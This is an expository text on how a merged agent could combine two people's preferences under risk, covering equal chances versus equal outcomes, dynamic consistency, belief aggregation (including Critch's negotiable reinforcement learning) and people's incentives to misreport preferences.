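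If someone tosses a coin for a prize instead of keeping it, the weight they must give to equal chances in Saito's model, δ, depends on how strongly they feel envy and guilt. Suppose a person subtracts 1 for each unit by which the other person is ahead, and 0.6 for each unit by which the other is behind. Keeping a prize of 1 is then worth 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. A coin toss is worth 0.5 when judged by expected payoffs, but its results are worth only −0.3 on average, because winning is worth 0.4 and losing is worth −1. The toss is at least as good as keeping the prize only if δ is 0.875 or more. Less envy would lower this threshold, but with guilt at 0.6 it could not fall below two-thirds. These values for envy and guilt are common assumptions in research on inequality, so people who toss the coin either care mostly about chances or feel more guilt about being ahead than those assumptions allow.

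Ben-Porath, Gilboa and Schmeidler (1997), in *On the Measurement of Inequality under Uncertainty*, propose a broader family of rules. The agent keeps several sets of weights, each with a weight for every person in every result, and scores a lottery using whichever set gives the lowest total. In Mongin and Pivato's example, one set gives Alice 0.3 if the coin lands heads and 0.4 if it lands tails, and gives Bob 0.2 and 0.1. Swapping the two people, the two results or both produces three more sets.

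The award to Alice then scores 0.3, because the least favourable sets give her a total weight of 0.3. The toss scores 0.4 and the courier 0.5. The family includes averages of an ex ante and an ex post Gini measure, but Mongin and Pivato note that it's unclear how to choose a member of such a wide family, or what the weights mean.

Fleurbaey complains that mixing the approaches combines their drawbacks, and the Gini example with δ = ½ shows both. The agent prefers dialysis, at 0.45, to the toss, at 0.375, although both patients prefer the toss. If dialysis were worth only 0.3 to each patient, the agent would prefer the toss, although it values either result of the toss at only 0.25. Gajdos and Maurin, who have developed more general mixtures, openly accept the first drawback. Their agent has to follow a shared preference only if people agree both before and after the outcome is known. In the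 example, the patients agree on the toss beforehand, but the loser would rather have had dialysis.

### Which premise to give up

| Repair | What it gives up | Where that is most reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| Broome: unfairness as part of the outcome | The freedom to mix outcomes in any proportion | The group can agree in advance what counts as unfair and how bad it is |
| Karni: utilities for procedures | The equivalence of different procedures that give the same chances | The members already value fair treatment for one another |
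| Epstein and Segal: a quadratic function of expectations | The independence axiom for the merged agent | People with equal claims want something that cannot be divided |
| Fleurbaey: results converted to equal distributions | Unanimity about some gambles that produce unequal results | Losses would be severe, and the group could have avoided them |
| Saito, and Ben-Porath and colleagues: mixed rules | Independence, and unanimity about some gambles | Both complaints matter, and the group can agree how to weigh them |

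Alice and Bob may not need any of these repairs for a one-off decision about a kidney, since they can toss a coin before they build the agent. They need a repair if the agent will face many such decisions that nobody can list in advance.

The choice between equal chances and equal outcomes depends mainly on which complaint the agent should be able to answer. If Bob would accept losing as long as he had a fair chance, an ex ante rule, which equalizes chances, is enough, and it never overrules a preference that he and Alice share. If he could not accept a ruinous loss even after a fair toss, the agent needs an ex post rule, which looks at outcomes, and he and Alice have to let it refuse some gambles they would both take.

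## Keeping to a fair plan after chance has decided

An agent that values equal chances has to know when to stop tossing coins. Machina's *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (1989) illustrates this with the mother from Karni's Disney World example, who now has a single treat and would rather toss a coin than give it to either of her two children. In the retelling in *When Fair Isn’t Fair* (Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues, 2020), Abby wins the toss, and Ben argues that their mother should toss again because she prefers a toss to giving Abby the treat. She replies that he has had his chance.

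Suppose the mother adds up the square roots of the children's expected utilities. As with the kidney, a toss then scores 1.41 and giving the treat to either child scores 1, and both scores stay the same after Abby wins. If the mother considers only what can still happen, she will keep tossing and neither child will ever get the treat. If she tosses again once after Ben loses, but would not have done the same for Abby, Ben's chance of winning was really 75%.

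In decision theory, "consequentialism" means considering only what can still happen. An agent that does this and always carries out its plans must satisfy the independence axiom. The mother violates the axiom, so she must either abandon her plan or take the past into account. Machina defended taking it into account. On this view, a risk that Ben has already borne is over but still affects what he can claim now. Andreoni and colleagues call people like the mother "resolute", a term from the philosopher Edward McClennen.

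A mother who maximised an unweighted sum would be indifferent to a second toss, so Ben could not use this argument on her, but she would also have been indifferent to the first toss.

### A couple deciding where to live

In 2022 Garrabrant, who favours the Nash solution when people's utilities are hard to compare, argued that a merged agent should reject the independence axiom. His example is a married couple choosing a permanent home. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. Bob also has an 80% chance of getting a job offer in California. Moving there would be much better for him than either city, and about as good as Boston for Alice. The couple will take the offer if it comes, but they have to decide where to go if it doesn't.

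The utilities below fit this description. The couple multiply their expected utilities, as in the Nash solution with a disagreement point of zero.

| | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| Boston | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.12 |
| California | 0.3 | 1 | 0.30 |
| 80% California, otherwise Atlanta | 0.34 | 0.84 | 0.286 |
| 80% California, otherwise Boston | 0.30 | 0.88 | 0.264 |

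If California were impossible, the couple would choose Boston over Atlanta. While the California offer is pending, they plan to choose Atlanta if it falls through. The product of their expected utilities depends on percentage gains and losses, which change when California is possible. If California were impossible, choosing Atlanta over Boston would raise Alice's utility by two-thirds but halve Bob's. While the offer is pending, the same choice raises Alice's expected utility by 13% and lowers Bob's by less than 5%. Their preference reverses whenever the chance of an offer is above 12.5%.

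(If the couple can also use a lottery to choose between the two cities, their best option without California is a 25% chance of Atlanta, with a product of 0.1225. With the offer pending, Atlanta for certain is still the best fallback.)

No weighted sum produces this reversal. With weights *a* for Alice and *b* for Bob, Boston's lead over Atlanta is

(0.3*a* + 0.4*b*) − (0.5*a* + 0.2*b*) = 0.2(*b* − *a*).

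California adds the same amount to both plans, and the couple need a fallback only 20% of the time, so Boston's lead becomes 0.04(*b* − *a*), which is smaller than before but has the same sign. The agent therefore chooses Boston in both cases if Bob's weight is larger, and Atlanta in both if Alice's is larger.

### Paying to go round in a circle

The usual objection to such preferences is that a stranger could exploit them. Suppose the couple hold reservations in Boston in case the offer falls through. While they wait, the stranger asks for a penny to swap these for reservations in Atlanta, and they accept because they prefer the plan that ends in Atlanta. If the offer falls through, Boston has the higher product again, so they pay another penny to change back, and end up with their original reservations and two pennies less. If the offer comes, they have spent one penny on reservations they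 will never use.

Garrabrant answers that the couple would refuse the second exchange. They chose Atlanta because Bob was doing so well in the other possible futures, and they still count those futures after learning they didn't happen. Garrabrant calls this being updateless. The couple choose the best policy in advance and then follow it, as Machina's mother does. Garrabrant would apply the same reasoning even if they had never discussed a fallback. If the money for Bob's job disappeared overnight, they could ask what they would have agreed beforehand and do that.

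The answer protects the couple's pennies, but it requires them to ignore a preference that follows from the product of their remaining utilities. Critics have questioned whether they should ignore it.

One commenter proposed keeping the independence axiom and making the couple's utility depend on whether the offer came. This resembles Broome's treatment of unfairness as part of the outcome. "Atlanta after a failed offer" could be better than "Boston after a failed offer", even though Boston is better when no offer was ever possible. However, the couple would choose Boston if the chance of an offer had been 10% and Atlanta if it had been 80%, although no offer came in either case. The description of the outcome would therefore have to include the odds as well. That is awkward for the commenter, who had objected to Garrabrant's couple because their values depend on their beliefs about probabilities.

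Another commenter argued that Alice and Bob would both do better with an insurance policy. Suppose Alice gains 1.5 units of utility for each unit Bob gives up. They could agree on Boston as the fallback and have Bob transfer 0.0375 of his utility to Alice if the offer comes. Bob would then expect 0.85 and Alice 0.345, which is better for both than the plan that ends in Atlanta. But if Alice gained only one unit for each unit Bob gave up, the insurance would not help, because Bob prefers Boston to Atlanta by exactly as much as Alice prefers Atlanta to Boston.

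Garrabrant agrees that if the couple can transfer utility freely at a fixed rate, they should maximise the sum at that rate and use payments to share the gains. He had them decide where to spend the rest of their lives because money might not compensate for a decision that big. Two patients who need the same kidney can't easily insure each other either. Insurance therefore reduces the number of cases in which a group needs a plan like the couple's, but doesn't eliminate them.

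The same commenter pointed out that Bob still wants to live in Boston after the offer fails. His promise doesn't change that preference, though living there would now anger Alice. Garrabrant replied that the preferences belong to the couple, not to Bob. This is reasonable if Alice and Bob have given control to a merged agent that no longer takes instructions from either of them. If Bob can still refuse to move, he has the same incentive to withdraw as someone who has lost a coin toss over the weights.

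Bob could also complain about the outcome itself. If the offer fails, he loses the job and has to live in the city he likes least, while Alice gets her favourite. A third commenter thought it more natural to help whoever has had worse luck, which here would mean going to Boston. The couple can answer that the plan gave Bob excellent prospects. Whether that is enough depends on whether they care about fair chances or fair outcomes, which being updateless doesn't settle.

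### Deciding before and after the coin lands

Alice and Bob disagree about when to decide as well as where to live. If they choose a fallback in advance, Alice expects 0.34 and Bob 0.84. If they wait and then choose Boston, Alice expects 0.30 and Bob 0.88. In other cases, waiting is worse for everyone.

In *Ex-Ante Prioritarianism Violates Sequential Ex-Ante Pareto*, Gustafsson (2022) constructs such a case to criticise rules that give priority to people with lower expectations. In a numerical version, Alice and Bob each have a utility of 1, and someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the merged agent can either leave their utilities unchanged or raise Alice's to 1.6 and lower Bob's to 0.5. If it lands tails, the agent has the same choice with Alice and Bob swapped.

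Suppose the agent maximizes the sum of the square roots of Alice's and Bob's expected utilities. If it leaves them alone, each gets 1. If it makes the change, one gets 1.6 and the other gets 0.5, and a fair coin decides who gets which. Once the coin has landed, leaving them alone scores 2 and the change scores 1.97, so the agent always leaves them alone. But before the toss, Alice, Bob and the agent would all prefer a plan to make the change however the coin lands, because each person would then expect (1.6 + 0.5)/2 = 1.05 and the plan would score 2.05.

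| What the agent maximises | Choice after the toss | Plan before the toss |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of expected utilities | Change | Change |
| Sum of square roots of expected utilities | No change | Change |
| Product of expected utilities | No change | Change |
| Lowest expected utility | No change | Change |
| Fleurbaey's measure of outcomes | No change | No change |

This is a serious problem for ex ante rules, because their main advantage over ex post rules was that they never overruled a preference shared by everyone. Gustafsson shows that the problem arises for any rule that gives priority to lower expectations, provided the agent considers each choice separately. An agent using Fleurbaey's rule, which converts each outcome into an equally good equal distribution, makes the same choice at both times, but only by rejecting the change that both people would have wanted before the toss.

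Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, showed why the weighted sum is special here. Suppose the agent will face one set of attainable utilities, S, with probability *p*, and another set, T, otherwise. It could plan in advance what to choose from each set. The expected utilities that such plans can produce form a third set, *p*S + (1 − *p*)T. If *f* stands for the agent's choice from a set, timing makes no difference when

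*f*(*p*S + (1 − *p*)T) = *p* *f*(S) + (1 − *p*)*f*(T).

The left side is the result of planning ahead, and the right side is the average result of waiting. Myerson proved that any rule that satisfies this linearity condition and always chooses a point on the Pareto frontier must maximise a weighted sum. Maximising a weighted sum satisfies the condition when there are no ties, because the expected total is *p* times the total from S plus (1 − *p*) times the total from T. The agent therefore gets the highest expected total by getting the highest total from each.

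Myerson also considered a weaker condition, concavity, under which waiting may be worse than planning ahead but never makes anyone better off, so nobody has a reason to argue for a later decision. If a rule must also choose from the frontier and satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives, only the weighted sum and the egalitarian rule remain. The Nash solution violates concavity because Bob gains by waiting in the couple's case.

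A group that has no common scale for its members' utilities can still partly recover Myerson's result. *Timing effect in bargaining and ex ante efficiency* keeps three of Nash's conditions but replaces independence of irrelevant alternatives with a weak form of linearity, which yields the range-normalised sum. *Rational Bargaining* (Peitler, 2023) derives the same rule by requiring, among other things, that randomising over actions can never make the group strictly better or worse off.

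But if the agent recalculates the ranges for every new set of options, its weights change, so it cannot satisfy the full linearity condition. Alice and Bob could instead calculate the ranges once, from all three options. Alice's scale would then run from 0.3 to 0.5 and Bob's from 0.2 to 1. Atlanta would score 1 and Boston 0.25, with or without the offer. The agent would keep to its plan, but it would be indifferent between Atlanta and California, which the couple did not intend.

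#### A disaster and the promise to help its victims

*Catastrophic Risk and Egalitarian Principles for Risk Transfer Mechanisms* (Prettenthaler, 2008) applies Myerson's result to disaster relief. In its example, there is a 5% chance of a disaster. Under one policy, two people get utilities of 500 and 1,000 if there is no disaster, and 1,000 and 400 if there is one, so their expected utilities are 525 and 970. After a disaster, the government could instead use transfers to give each person 500.

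A government that maximises the lowest expected utility plans to make no transfers, because transfers would leave the first person with an expected utility of only 500. But if the disaster happens, the second person is the worst off, with 400, so the government now wants to make the transfers. A government that maximises the sum keeps to the plan, since the total is 1,400 without transfers and 1,000 with them.

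The government could also be consistent by finding the lowest utility in each outcome and averaging those, instead of using the sum. With transfers after a disaster, the average is 500. Without them, it is 0.95 × 500 + 0.05 × 400 = 495. The government would therefore plan to make the transfers and would still want to make them after a disaster.

But like the ex post agent that chose dialysis over the toss, this government sometimes has to overrule a gamble that everyone prefers. In an example by Myerson, two people would rather toss a coin for 10 or nothing than have 4 each, and Prettenthaler doubts that a true egalitarian would accept the result. Prettenthaler concludes that a society that insists on looking after the worst-off victims can't let its members take whatever risks they like. This follows if the society will always step in afterwards, because people can then gamble and leave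 others to cover their losses.

#### Where a plan begins

Gustafsson considers the reply that Garrabrant and Machina would give, that the agent should judge every choice by the plan that looked best at the start. In the coin case, the agent would then make the change whichever way the coin landed, and everyone would have the better prospects.

It is hard to decide what counts as the start. If each decision-maker starts from their own first choice, the problem can return. Suppose one official makes the decision if the coin lands heads and another makes it if the coin lands tails, and neither has made a decision before. Each one's starting point comes after the toss, so each refuses the change, and together they give Alice and Bob the worse prospects. Starting from the beginning of time would avoid this, but people who might never have been born may have had no definite expected wellbeing then.

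A merged agent has a better answer than most decision-makers, because it can start from the merger. That date isn't arbitrary, since it is when Alice and Bob agreed to share their prospects. The answer is less convincing for people who join later and for children born after the merger, because they never had a share in the original gamble.

Gustafsson also objects that a resolute agent stops helping the worse off. If the coin lands heads, the agent knows that making the change will leave Bob with 0.5 and Alice with 1.6, and that not making it would leave them both with 1. It still makes the change because of what would have happened on tails. Someone who wanted the agent to give priority to the badly off would see this as a failure, while someone who only wanted Alice and Bob to have equal prospects would see it as keeping the agreement.

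### Whether people want chances for their own sake

Machina's mother is fictional, and real people might not share her preferences. Miao and Zhong (2018), in *Probabilistic Social Preference*, tested this by showing each participant two ways to divide money between themselves and an anonymous recipient. Participants chose the probability of each division, in steps of ten percentage points, and a substantial number chose to randomise.

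Two of the choices help to show what participants wanted. In both, the participant got nothing and set the chance that the recipient would get $20, rather than nothing in the first case or $10 in the second. Someone who cares only about expected payoffs, and thinks the recipient should get an expected $10 or less, should choose a chance of 50% or less in the first case and zero in the second. Of 157 participants in one experiment, 42.7% chose 50% or less in the first case, but only 22.3% chose zero in the second. In a further experiment, the figures were 48.9% and 18.4%.

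Because expectations alone don't explain the choices and outcomes alone don't explain the randomising, Miao and Zhong combine the two concerns, as Saito does. They add a penalty that grows with the square of the inequality, because Saito's model predicts that nobody would strictly prefer to randomise when the alternative is that both people get nothing.

Sandroni, Ludwig and Kircher, who ran the Red Cross experiment, found that people randomised when their choice affected someone else's payoff, whether or not that person knew about the choice. They found little sign of randomising in similar choices that affected only the participant. This fits the idea that people randomise to be fair. But Agranov, Healy and Nielsen found that a sizeable fraction of people randomised in every kind of question they studied, even when one option was plainly better. Some of the randomising in these experiments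 may therefore have nothing to do with fairness.

### Whether people keep to a fair plan

Andreoni and colleagues tested whether people would act like Machina's mother once chance had partly decided. Participants at a university in San Diego helped allocate 20 lottery tickets between two poor families in Kenya, and the family with the winning ticket received $10. A computer had already allocated ten tickets, often unequally, and each participant allocated the other ten.

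If the computer gave eight tickets to the first family and two to the second, for example, most participants gave two of their own tickets to the first family and eight to the second, so that each family had ten. If the winning ticket was one of the participant's ten, the participant unexpectedly learned this and could allocate those ten again, without knowing which of them had won.

A resolute person would leave the tickets alone, since the families had equal chances in the original draw. But people most often switched to a five-five split, which accounted for 44.3% of the decisions they could revise across the four main versions of the experiment (239 participants). Only 17.2% followed the mother's example by equalising the overall chances and then keeping that allocation.

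The switch undoes the original fairness. If the computer gives all ten of its tickets to the first family, a participant can equalise the chances by giving the other ten to the second family. But if the participant will split those ten equally whenever one of them wins, the first family's chance is 75%, because it wins whenever one of the computer's tickets wins and half the time otherwise.

Participants did not seem to switch by accident, and they kept switching after practice. Many also cared enough to turn down extra money for the families. In one test, after making their final allocation, participants could add ten cents to the prize by giving all their tickets to the family they had favoured less, or to a random family if they had split the tickets equally. They refused 67% of the time.

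One explanation is that people want equal overall chances but can't resist changing their minds. If so, they should welcome a way to stop themselves. In a version with 72 participants, people could give up the opportunity to revise. They did so in 40.6% of decisions, asked to keep the opportunity in 30.2% and were indifferent in the rest. But the people who gave it up were mostly those who had not been revising. Participants who had switched from equal overall chances to an equal split at both earlier opportunities gave up the opportunity in only 17% of their choices and asked to keep it in more than half.

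Andreoni and colleagues also asked 46 participants to write instructions in advance for what to do if one of their tickets won. About two-thirds of the initial allocations equalised the overall chances. Yet 57% of the instructions called for an equal split of the participant's own tickets, and only 16% kept the overall chances equal. Andreoni and colleagues conclude that most people apply a simple rule of treating the families equally in whatever situation they are considering. In written comments, some participants said they had used the same logic both times, and nobody mentioned a conflict.

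This is good evidence that people don't automatically think like Machina's mother, but it doesn't show that her answer to Ben is wrong. The participants had made no promise to either family, and neither family had agreed to the draw. Ben, by contrast, watched the coin land. People might be more willing to keep to a plan if the winner could complain about a second draw.

The same pattern could undermine public policies, and Andreoni and colleagues give health insurance as an example. Before anyone falls ill, it may seem fair to let everyone buy insurance at a price that reflects their risk. Once some uninsured people are ill, it seems fair to make insurers accept them at an ordinary price. But if people expect this, they have less reason to buy insurance while they are healthy.

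A merged agent that takes new instructions from its members after each chance event would probably face the same pressure. If Alice and Bob want it to keep to a plan that equalises their chances, they have to tell it in advance which draws count and what to do when one of them asks for another draw.

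## When the individuals disagree about the facts or can misreport their preferences

A draw can equalise Alice's and Bob's chances only if they agree on what the chances are. Harsanyi's theorem similarly assumes that everyone accepts the probabilities in its lotteries. But people often disagree about the odds, for example when they vote on a treaty or invest in a company. A merged agent also has to learn what people want, and asking them may be the only way.

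### Why the theorem needs shared beliefs

Suppose Alice and Bob have ordered a cake. Alice is 90% sure that it will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. The merged agent can promise Alice a bottle of wine if the cake is red, or the same bottle if the cake is green. Alice prefers the first promise and Bob doesn't care, so under Strong Pareto the agent must prefer it too. If the agent values her wine equally whatever the cake's colour, it must therefore consider red more likely than green. But if the wine is for Bob, then by the same reasoning the agent must consider green more likely than red.

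No agent with a single set of probabilities can do both. It could avoid the conflict by giving one person no weight, but then it would act only for the other. Mongin showed in 1995 that Harsanyi's theorem breaks down when people have different beliefs. He later traced the problem to differences in utility and belief that "cancel out", as *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* (Pivato and Tchouante, 2024) describes them.

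According to Mongin and Pivato, a group whose members disagree about probabilities has to choose between two approaches that are compatible when everyone agrees. It can judge options by people's own expectations, even if no single set of probabilities would support all of its choices. Or it can form its own probabilities and sometimes reject an option that everyone prefers.

### Agreeing for opposite reasons

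*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) uses a duel to show why a group might want to reject an option that all its members prefer. Two gentlemen have agreed to fight, and either can still back down. Each has a utility of 1 if he wins, 0 if there is no duel and −5 if he dies, so he will fight if he thinks his chance of winning is above five-sixths, or about 83%. If each is 85% sure of winning, the duel is worth 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.1 to each, and both want to fight.

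With equal weights, the duel has a total utility of −4 whoever wins. The men agree to fight only because they disagree about the facts, and no shared belief could make both of them want to fight. Mongin called this spurious unanimity. Gilboa and colleagues argue only that the men's agreement gives society no reason to endorse the duel, not that the duel should be stopped.

Gilboa and colleagues therefore restrict the Pareto condition to options whose outcomes have probabilities that everyone agrees on. Harsanyi's argument still works for those options, so the agent must maximise a weighted sum of utilities. Its probabilities must also be a weighted average of the individuals' probabilities, although ruling out negative weights takes further conditions. The proof starts from an event that everyone considers 50% likely. Everyone is indifferent between getting a prize if it happens and getting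 the prize if it doesn't, so the agent must be too, and must also consider the event 50% likely. From this, they show that the agent's probability for any event is a linear function of the individuals' probabilities for it. In the duel, equal weights give each man a 50% chance of winning, and the agent prefers no duel.

*Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) describes a similar 2016 theorem by Danan and colleagues, which uses a different restriction. The agent must follow a shared preference only when people also agree about how good the relevant outcomes are, and utilities still combine as a weighted sum.

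But people can also agree about a probability for incompatible reasons. In *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, Dietrich (2021) imagines people who all think Brexit will harm the British economy. Some believe government advisers predicted harm and were telling the truth, while others believe the advisers denied that Brexit would do harm and were mistaken.

People may also each hold part of the evidence. Suppose a prize worth 1 to both Alice and Bob is in one of three boxes. Alice has seen that the first box is empty, and Bob has seen that the second is empty. Each thinks the other two boxes are equally likely, so both give the third box a 50% chance. Both would rather have something worth 0.6 for certain than bet on the third box, and the restricted condition requires the agent to share that preference. Yet their combined evidence shows that the prize is in the third box. Averaging their probabilities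 misses this, because it gives the boxes chances of 25%, 25% and 50%. Pivato and Tchouante raise this type of case, which Mongin and Pivato call complementary ignorance, as an objection to Gilboa and colleagues.

### Averaging beliefs by multiplication

Dietrich also objects to ordinary averages because the result can depend on whether the group averages before or after it learns something. In Dietrich's version of the duel, the second man might win because he is stronger or because he has a better weapon. The first man gives these possibilities 5% and 10%, and gives himself an 85% chance of winning. The second man gives them 15% and 70%, which leaves the first man with 15%. Averaging the two men's probabilities gives the first man a 50% chance of winning.

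Both men then learn that the second man does not have a better weapon. If the group averages their probabilities first and then updates, the first man's chance of winning rises to 50/60, or about 83%. If the men update separately, they arrive at 94% and 50%, which average 72%. In this version the second man doesn't mind dying, so the group's average utility is 0.5 if the first man wins and −2 if the second man does. The duel's expected utility for the group is about 0.08 at 83% and −0.19 at 72%. Whether the group wants a duel therefore depends on whether it averages the men's probabilities before or after updating.

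A geometric average avoids this. With equal weights, the group multiplies the two men's probabilities for each possibility, takes the square root and rescales the results to add up to one. The first man's chance is then about 80% after the news, whichever way the group calculates it. This is because the news doesn't change the ratios between each man's probabilities for the remaining possibilities, and the ratios in a geometric average depend only on those. The geometric average also gives the right answer about the boxes, because multiplying by zero eliminates the first two and leaves the third with 100%.

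Dietrich proves that a group can maximise expected utility and update its beliefs consistently only by combining its members' utilities as a weighted sum and their beliefs geometrically. The theorem assumes that the group's preferences change continuously with those of its members, and that the group is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are indifferent and have exactly the same beliefs. It does not cover cases with only two possible states of the world. The weights for beliefs can differ from those for utilities, so Bob could have little influence on the group's forecasts and still have an equal claim on its help.

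Geometric averaging lets anyone with a positive weight veto a possibility by giving it a probability of zero, even if they are wrong. That makes the method risky for a group with an overconfident member.

### An agent that settles bets

An agent that judges options by people's own expectations behaves very differently. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) studies two parties who build a machine to act for them and choose its policy in advance. They know each other's beliefs and still disagree. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy is better for one party without being worse for the other, when each judges by their own beliefs.

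Since the machine can randomise between policies, the ruler argument about the Pareto frontier applies again. Every Pareto optimal policy maximises

w₁E₁[U₁] + w₂E₂[U₂]

for some weights w₁ and w₂, where E₁ is an expectation based on Alice's beliefs and E₂ one based on Bob's.

Suppose the machine makes one observation, *o*, and then takes an action, *a*. Alice's expected utility is the sum, over all possible observations, of the probability she gives each one times the utility she expects if it occurs. Bob's works the same way. The machine can choose a different action for each observation, so it maximises the total by choosing, for each *o*, the action that maximises

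w₁P₁(*o*) × E₁[U₁ given *o* and *a*] + w₂P₂(*o*) × E₂[U₂ given *o* and *a*].

P₁(*o*) and P₂(*o*) are the probabilities that Alice and Bob gave to the observation in advance. The machine judges each person's interests by that person's own beliefs, and multiplies each person's weight by the probability they gave to the observation. If there are many observations, it uses the probability that each person gave to the whole sequence, given the machine's actions. If Alice and Bob share the same beliefs, these probabilities are always equal, so their relative weights stay fixed, as Harsanyi's do.

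Critch illustrates the result with the red or green cake. A whole cake is worth 30 to whoever gets it, half a cake is worth 20, and no cake is worth 0. The machine starts with a weight of 0.5 on each individual and sees the colour before it divides the cake.

| Colour | Alice's weight | Bob's weight | All to Alice | Half each | All to Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.45 | 0.05 | 13.5 | 10 | 1.5 |
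| Green | 0.05 | 0.45 | 1.5 | 10 | 13.5 |

The machine gives the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Before they see the cake, each expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27, compared with 20 from sharing it.

No fixed weights can achieve this. If each person's weight is less than twice the other's, the machine always halves the cake and each person gets 20. If one weight is more than twice the other, that person gets every cake, whatever its colour. If one weight is exactly twice the other, the machine is indifferent between halving the cake and giving it all to the person with the larger weight, but the other person still can't expect more than 20.

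In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) compare the machine to someone who holds the money for a bet on whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959. The year matters to the gamblers only because it decides who gets paid. In the cake example, such a bet is worthwhile only if Alice and Bob disagree enough. If Alice were 60% sure of red and Bob 60% sure of green, the machine would still halve the cake, because each would expect only 18 from the bet.

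### A test on a frozen lake

Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) built a simple agent of this kind in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*. The agent acts for two principals and moves around a grid that represents a frozen lake. The first wants it to reach one goal and believes that every move succeeds. The second wants it to reach another goal and believes that each move has a 20% chance of sliding the agent onto the wrong square.

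In the first test, every move succeeded. The agent set off towards the second principal's goal, but by the ninth frame it had made eight successful moves and turned towards the first principal's goal. The first principal had given that sequence a probability of 1 and the second had given it 0.8⁸, or about 0.17, so the first principal's weight had grown almost sixfold relative to the second's.

In the second test, the ice was slippery and the first move failed. The first principal had considered this impossible, so their weight immediately fell to zero and could never recover. The agent went to the second principal's goal.

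Desai and colleagues also estimated the losing principal's expected reward at each step by running 100 simulations from each position under that principal's own beliefs. In the first test, the second principal's expected reward fell sharply once the agent turned, and in the second test, the first principal's fell immediately. Desai and colleagues warn that losing principals may be tempted to end the cooperation, as people may be after losing a coin toss.

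### Whether the worse predictor should lose priority

If the cake is red, Bob can't complain that the plan favoured Alice from the start, because they had equal weights, both expected 27, and he would have received the cake if he had been right. There is also a practical reason to allow such plans. Critch and Russell hope that two countries will be less likely to race each other to build separate AI systems if each expects to do better with a shared one.

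But the bet lowers total utility whatever the colour of the cake, because halving the cake gives a total of 40 and giving it all to one person gives 30. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, argue that trade based on different tastes is desirable because tastes can't be wrong, whereas trade based on incompatible beliefs may mean somebody is mistaken. They would count an agreement as an improvement only if everyone would expect to gain from it under some shared belief. The cake bet fails this test because Alice gains only if the chance of red is above two-thirds, and Bob only if it is below one-third.

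Someone who thinks society should not endorse the duel therefore needs a reason to endorse the cake bet. The obvious reason is that losing a cake is much less serious than dying, but the machine's weights apply to everything it controls, and small disagreements add up. Suppose it divides a new cake every day. Alice expects 60% of cakes to be red, Bob expects 40%, and neither changes their mind. If Alice is right, then after 50 cakes, typically about 30 will have been red and 20 green, and her weight will be about 58 times Bob's. From then on she will probably get every cake, red or green.

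Bob's mistake does not make cake less valuable to him. Critch points out that the machine acts as if either Alice is right about both the facts and what is worth pursuing, or Bob is. Critch calls this a fiction, and predicting colours correctly does not make it true. Pivato and Tchouante argue that what the group should believe is a question about evidence, while how much each person's interests should count is a question of ethics, so one theorem should not have to settle both. They derive a weighted sum of utilities from a condition that places no limits on the group's beliefs. An agent designed this way could learn from Alice's better forecasts without giving Bob's interests less weight.

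This arrangement seems fairer when the agent controls things people can't do without, or when one person has had less access to information. But Alice and Bob both give up a bet they want, and one of them may then refuse to merge. They could compromise by letting the agent settle bets with part of their resources and divide the rest by fixed weights. One peer reviewer of *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* doubted that people would insist on a Pareto optimal policy, because they often prefer a fairer result.

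The same reviewer noted that people might be unwilling or unable to describe their beliefs precisely. Another thought the method would eliminate cheating because it rewards people for supplying an accurate model, but a person can still gain by lying, even in the cake example. Suppose Alice thinks the chance of red is 50% and Bob thinks it is 30%. If both are honest, the machine halves the cake whatever its colour. If Alice claims to be 62% sure of red, she gets the whole cake when it is red, and they still halve it when it is green. Judged by her true beliefs, her expected utility rises from 20 to 25. Critch lists incentives to misreport beliefs among the method's unsolved problems.

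### When exaggeration pays

Lying about preferences can be even easier. Suppose a merged agent chooses between three options, x, y and z, by adding up each individual's range-normalised utilities.

| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's true utility | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Bob's true utility | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
| True sum | 1.3 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Sum if Alice reports 0.2 for y | 1.3 | 1.2 | 0 |

If both are honest, the agent chooses y. If Alice instead reports a utility of only 0.2 for y, the agent chooses x, which raises her true utility from 0.6 to 1 and lowers Bob's from 1 to 0.3. Alice can still lie about where y falls between her best and worst options, even though the common scale prevents her from claiming that everything matters a thousand times more to her than to Bob.

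Bob can do the same by reporting 0 for x, which makes y win again by 1.2 to 1. If Alice then reports 0 for y, the two options tie at 1 each, and the agent can no longer tell that y is a better compromise than x. If only Alice is willing to lie, the agent rewards her for it, so equal weights don't guarantee equal treatment.

### Procedures that do not depend on honesty

Under random dictatorship, the agent picks one person at random and chooses the option that person says is best. Alice's report matters only if the agent picks her, and she then does best by naming her true favourite. In the example, x and y each have a 50% chance, so Alice expects 0.8 and Bob 0.65.

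But random dictatorship ignores compromises. In the holiday example, it would mean tossing a coin between Cardiff and Amsterdam, although both people prefer Bangkok to the coin toss. Lee and colleagues compare ordinary averaging of agents to random dictatorship for a similar reason. In their model, an agent's utility from an outcome is the logarithm of the probability that it would bring about that outcome.

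For example, suppose Alice, acting alone, would choose a film 40% of the time, a concert 0.01% of the time and a walk otherwise. Bob's probabilities are the same, but with the film and the concert swapped. Alone, each has an expected utility of about −0.67. If they average their probabilities, the film and the concert each have a 20% chance, and their expected utilities drop to −2.33 because each so often gets what they like least. If they use a geometric average, they go for a walk about 98% of the time and each gets about −0.60, which is better than acting alone. With only two outcomes, they would have no compromise like the walk.

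Part of this gain comes from an odd feature of the model. A walk every time would give Alice −0.51, so she wasn't maximising her own utility when she acted alone. The example still shows what people lose if they take turns at random instead of looking for common ground.

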